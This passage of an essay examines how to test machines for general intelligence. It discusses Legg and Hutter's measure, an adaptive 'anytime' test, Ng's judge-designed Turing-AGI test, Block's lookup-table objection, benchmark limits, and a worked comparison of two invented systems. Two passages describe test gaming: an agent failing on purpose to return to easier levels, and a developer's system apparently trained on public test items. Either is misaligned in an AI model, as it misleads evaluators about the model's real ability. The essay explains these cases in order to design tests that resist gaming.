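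The weights are also questionable. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, calculate that about 16 of the simplest environments would carry about 95% of the total weight. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that almost all environments need more than 100 bits to describe, yet have almost no influence on the score. A genius who was careless with trivial tasks would do badly. Winograd schemas would count for almost nothing, because a program short enough to have much weight couldn't contain the necessary facts about suitcases, permits and rivals.

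The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in. In a language with a built-in command for chess, the chess environment would need only a few bits, and Deep Blue's score would rise sharply. A difference of 30 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a billion. Legg and Hutter expected this problem to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the language was simple. But Leike and Hutter (2015) later proved, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, that the measure is "entirely subjective", because the ranking depends on the choice of language. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) suggests giving more weight to environments that a computer can run quickly. This avoids the uncomputability, but somebody still has to choose the weights.

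### A version that a tester could run

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe designed an "anytime" test, which a tester can stop at any moment and still get a score. They replaced K with a computable measure that counts running time as well as program length. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and the environments are balanced so that random actions earn 0 on average. The test works as follows:

1. Start at complexity level 1 with a time limit of one microsecond.
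2. Choose an environment near the current level that the agent has not met before.
3. Let the agent act until time runs out, and record its average reward, R.
4. Multiply the complexity level by 1 + R/2, and increase the time limit by half.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the test ends. The score is the average of all the values of R.

The tester doesn't need to know in advance how fast or clever the agent is. The time limit rises above one second after 35 rounds, which take about three seconds in total, so even a slow agent soon has time to act.

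Step 4 also discourages agents from cheating by failing on purpose to return to an easier level. If every failure lowered the level by the same amount, an agent could earn nearly 1 on an easy environment, score −0.01 on the next to return to the easy level, and average about 0.5 indefinitely. Under the actual rule, a reward of 1 at level 8 raises the level to 12, and the agent needs a reward of about −0.67 to get back to 8, so it averages only about 0.17.

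The ban on repeated environments prevents an agent from memorizing them, but a developer with a copy of the generator could still train on unlimited practice material. The score also depends on which environments the generator can produce. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe did not expect the generator to produce even the game of checkers by chance, and they noted that its environments would almost never contain other intelligent agents. A person would therefore have to design any test of whether an agent can tell who knows a secret or who broke a promise.

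### Letting a judge choose the task

People can choose tasks that matter to them without first defining the whole range of tasks. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Andrew Ng (2026) proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" in which a judge designs several days of work for an AI system or a skilled person. The test-taker gets a computer with a web browser and software such as Zoom. For example, it might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with ongoing feedback. The AI system passes if it does the job as well as a skilled person.

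Ng wants a new test mainly because businesses that promise artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually set a much lower bar than the public expects. He also argues that developers tune their models, at least indirectly, to any test set chosen in advance. In his test, the judge can design any experience and doesn't reveal it beforehand. Developers could still train their systems on many kinds of remote work, but a system that learned most such jobs this way would have the usefulness Ng wants to measure.

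Relying on judges makes results hard to repeat. Legg and Hutter point out that the verdict in a Turing test depends on who the judges are. In one case, judges mistook a woman for a machine because they thought no human could know so much about Shakespeare. Judges in Ng's test assess the quality of work, which is easier than assessing humanness, but one judge may choose a much harder job than another.

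Suppose one system matches skilled people at 90% of remote jobs and another at 70%, and each attempts one randomly chosen job. They get the same result 66% of the time, and 7% of the time only the weaker system passes. Even with 20 jobs, the weaker system's score has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. If each job takes three days, one person would need 60 working days to do all 20 as a human comparison.

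To make the comparison fairer, the tester should collect developers' final systems before several judges write the tasks, then give the same tasks to every system and to people. Publishing the tasks and recordings afterwards lets others check the marking. But the next generation of systems will need new tasks, so scores from different years will be only roughly comparable.

The method also works for tests of reference. Once a system is final, a judge could decide to ask about family nicknames, or about the word "here" in a phone call between two cities. The items would be new in kind as well as in wording.

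### Right answers from the wrong process

A pass, even on a new task, doesn't show how the system found its answers. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. When a judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would sound like a thoughtful person even though it was only looking up its replies.

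Nobody could build such a machine for open conversation, because its table would need about 10^301 entries even if each of 1,000 words allowed just two sensible choices. But a table of answers to the 273 published Winograd sentences would fit on a few pages. Block's objection is therefore decisive against treating a pass on a published test as proof of intelligence, but it is a much weaker practical concern for long tests with new questions.

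Some philosophers also reject his conclusion about the imaginary machine. Hanoch Ben-Yami argues in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, reveals its lack of intelligence. Legg and Hutter judge an agent by how well it performs in a wide range of environments, however it works inside.

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues more generally that inferring a method from a success is a logical fallacy. Intelligence would produce right answers, but something else might too, just as you can't tell from missing cookies who took them. For ARC, he describes a scheme in which a program generates the possible grid patterns and people label each one with the transformations it could illustrate. A model that solved a puzzle this way would only be reproducing the labellers' decisions.

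The scheme is hardly feasible if taken literally. A grid of just 3 × 3 cells in ten colours has a billion possible patterns, and ARC grids can be 30 × 30. Labelling the kinds of transformation would be much easier, and training on synthetic puzzles comes close to that. *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) describes an older example, a program for IQ tests that used the fact that most questions came in a few formats, such as inserting a missing number.

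Roitblat is right that a score can't prove how a system works, but a tester only needs evidence. Kaas (2023), in *Transcendence*, defends the Turing test as inductive support for the claim that a machine has a certain kind of intelligence. A pass is strong evidence if a system that worked in some other way would probably have failed. Hidden items make it unlikely that a system passed by memorization, and pair scores make it unlikely that it passed through habits that ignore the special word.

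Raphaël Millière argues in *The Turing Tests of today are mistaken* that researchers should study the mechanisms behind a system's behaviour instead of chasing high scores. Such work can reveal shortcuts that the test items did not detect. But researchers still need behavioural tests to learn whether a mechanism works in new situations.

### Whether a sample can stand for general ability

A system may solve every item in the intended way and still be good only at that kind of item. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue that every data set is finite, specific and tied to a context, so none can measure general ability, and adding more data sets to a benchmark doesn't help. They compare general benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* picture book. The museum is supposed to hold everything in the world, in rooms such as "The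 Carrot Room", but its last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside.

One of their examples is SuperGLUE, a collection of language tasks that includes versions of the Winograd and Word-in-Context tests. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that its model DeBERTa had beaten the human score on SuperGLUE, and called this "an important milestone toward general AI". But SuperGLUE had just eight tasks, all in English. To build its predecessor, GLUE, researchers collected 30 proposals in an informal survey of colleagues, then narrowed them down partly for practical reasons such as licensing.

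An opinion poll can represent a larger population from a limited sample because pollsters know which population they are sampling. Nobody has a list of all the tasks that require intelligence, so the objection defeats the claim that a benchmark measures general ability. It does not defeat a narrower claim, such as one about pronouns in short English sentences on everyday subjects. Raji and colleagues recommend benchmarks for well-defined tasks. For broader questions they suggest other methods, such as analysing a system's errors or removing parts of it to see what each contributes.

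### When training covers almost everything

Armstrong's advice to test a chatbot on calculus has become harder to follow, because companies now train the same model on conversation, mathematics and much else. A developer could argue that a system trained on enough different tasks is general, whatever its makers intended. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) support part of this argument in *On the Measure of a Model*. They define generality as average performance over tasks from some distribution Q, and see no need to explain that performance by a hidden property called intelligence. If a robot plays handball, badminton and polo well, they would count it as general over those sports without looking for an underlying "athletic intelligence".

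Such broad training is not tuning as defined here. But the choice of Q causes the same problem as the choice of weights in Legg and Hutter's measure. A system can be general across the sports its developers chose and still fail at tennis. Chollet requires that a situation be new to the developers as well as the system, to catch such cases.

Experiments can partly settle the dispute. Suppose a system has practised 50 kinds of task and scores 92% on new examples of them. Judges then invent ten more kinds that people find equally easy. If the system scores 90% on those, its broad training has produced an ability that extends beyond the practised tasks, but if it scores 40%, the developers have covered many tasks one by one. The score may also fall between these, which is one reason to report a profile of results instead of a verdict.

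Hernández-Orallo, who helped devise the anytime test, now supports something similar. In August 2026, he and six colleagues published an article in *Science* on the future of AI evaluation. According to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), they reject the idea of a single ladder to human-level intelligence. They would ask whether a system's strengths and weaknesses suit a particular role, whether working with it empowers people, and whether using it benefits society.

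### Until no gap is left

The ARC Prize Foundation still compares machines with people, but it doesn't expect any one test to show that a machine has general intelligence. The foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, says in Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel* that AGI will have arrived when nobody can come up with problems that people can solve and AI can't. He adds that the foundation doesn't consider a system AGI because it succeeds on ARC-AGI-1, since the test covers a limited domain. On this view, near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 close one gap between AI and people, and the foundation keeps looking for others. It plans another test, ARC-AGI-4.

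Critics call this moving the goalposts. One commenter on Armstrong's first post complained of a "Turing Test of the gaps", in which testers demand that machines compose music once they can chat, then do calculus once they can compose. Armstrong answered that he would test each program on something other than its speciality. *Tests make creating AI hard* observes that people routinely face this accusation when they revise a test that failed to capture what they wanted. Roitblat sees the revisions as a tacit admission that solving a problem doesn't prove general intelligence.

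The complaint is fair if testers promise that a pass will show general intelligence and then withdraw the promise. It applies less to the foundation, since Kamradt gave his definition in 2025, long before any model did well on ARC-AGI-3. But his definition has other weaknesses. One remaining gap would be enough to deny that a system is AGI, even if it beat people at everything else. Test conditions may also cause a gap, as they did for some of the low scores on ARC-AGI-3. And finding no gaps means little unless people have searched hard for them. The foundation could make the definition firmer by stating in advance how many people will search, for how long, and how many ordinary people must be able to solve a task for that task to count.

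In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues instead fix the target at the abilities of a well-educated adult, divided into ten equally weighted areas that include memory, reasoning and knowledge. To guard against gaming, they advise testers to reword questions or use similar but distinct ones. They also warn that a strength can hide a weakness. A model that can't store new memories, for example, may keep a whole project in its context window. Since rewording doesn't detect practice on similar questions, testers also need some questions of a new kind.

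### A judgement on two invented systems

Suppose that two companies submit systems named Alder and Birch. The tester has written 400 Winograd schemas, published a random half of them and kept the other half private. People score about 96% on each half. After both systems are final, the tester writes 50 pairs of a new kind, in which a text gives a familiar word a new meaning that only some of the speakers use. New readers get 90% of these pairs right.

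| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Public sentences, item score | 95% | 95% |
| Hidden sentences, item score | 94% | 80% |
| Hidden schemas, pair score | 89% | 62% |
| New kind of item, pair score | 84% | 30% |

The public scores give no reason to prefer either system. Alder's item score is one point lower on the hidden sentences than on the public ones, which could easily be chance. Birch's is 15 points lower, with a standard error of about two. The tester split the schemas at random, so a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain Birch's drop. The tester also checks the saved records and finds that Birch received every sentence in full. Birch's developers most likely trained it on the public sentences, on purpose or not.

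The pair scores show that Birch failed 36% of the hidden pairs by naming the same party twice, a figure that is twice the difference between 80% and 62%. Alder failed 10% this way. Birch's results are close to those of a system that finds the right referents in about 60% of pairs and ignores the special word in the rest. Birch therefore has some real ability, but much less than its public score suggests.

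On the new kind of item, Birch's 30% is within one standard error of the 25% expected from guessing. Alder's 84% has a standard error of about five points, so Alder may be as good as the readers or somewhat worse. Its developers knew a test of reference was coming, but they could not have prepared it for this kind of item specifically unless they guessed the tester's idea.

The tester can reasonably certify that Alder identifies what words refer to in short English texts nearly as well as people do, including in one kind of text chosen after the system was final. For Birch, the tester should report the 62% and withhold the certificate. Neither company has grounds to advertise general intelligence, since every item tested what a word refers to in a short text. If Alder's makers want to claim more, they could submit it to judges who will choose several days of unrelated work for it.
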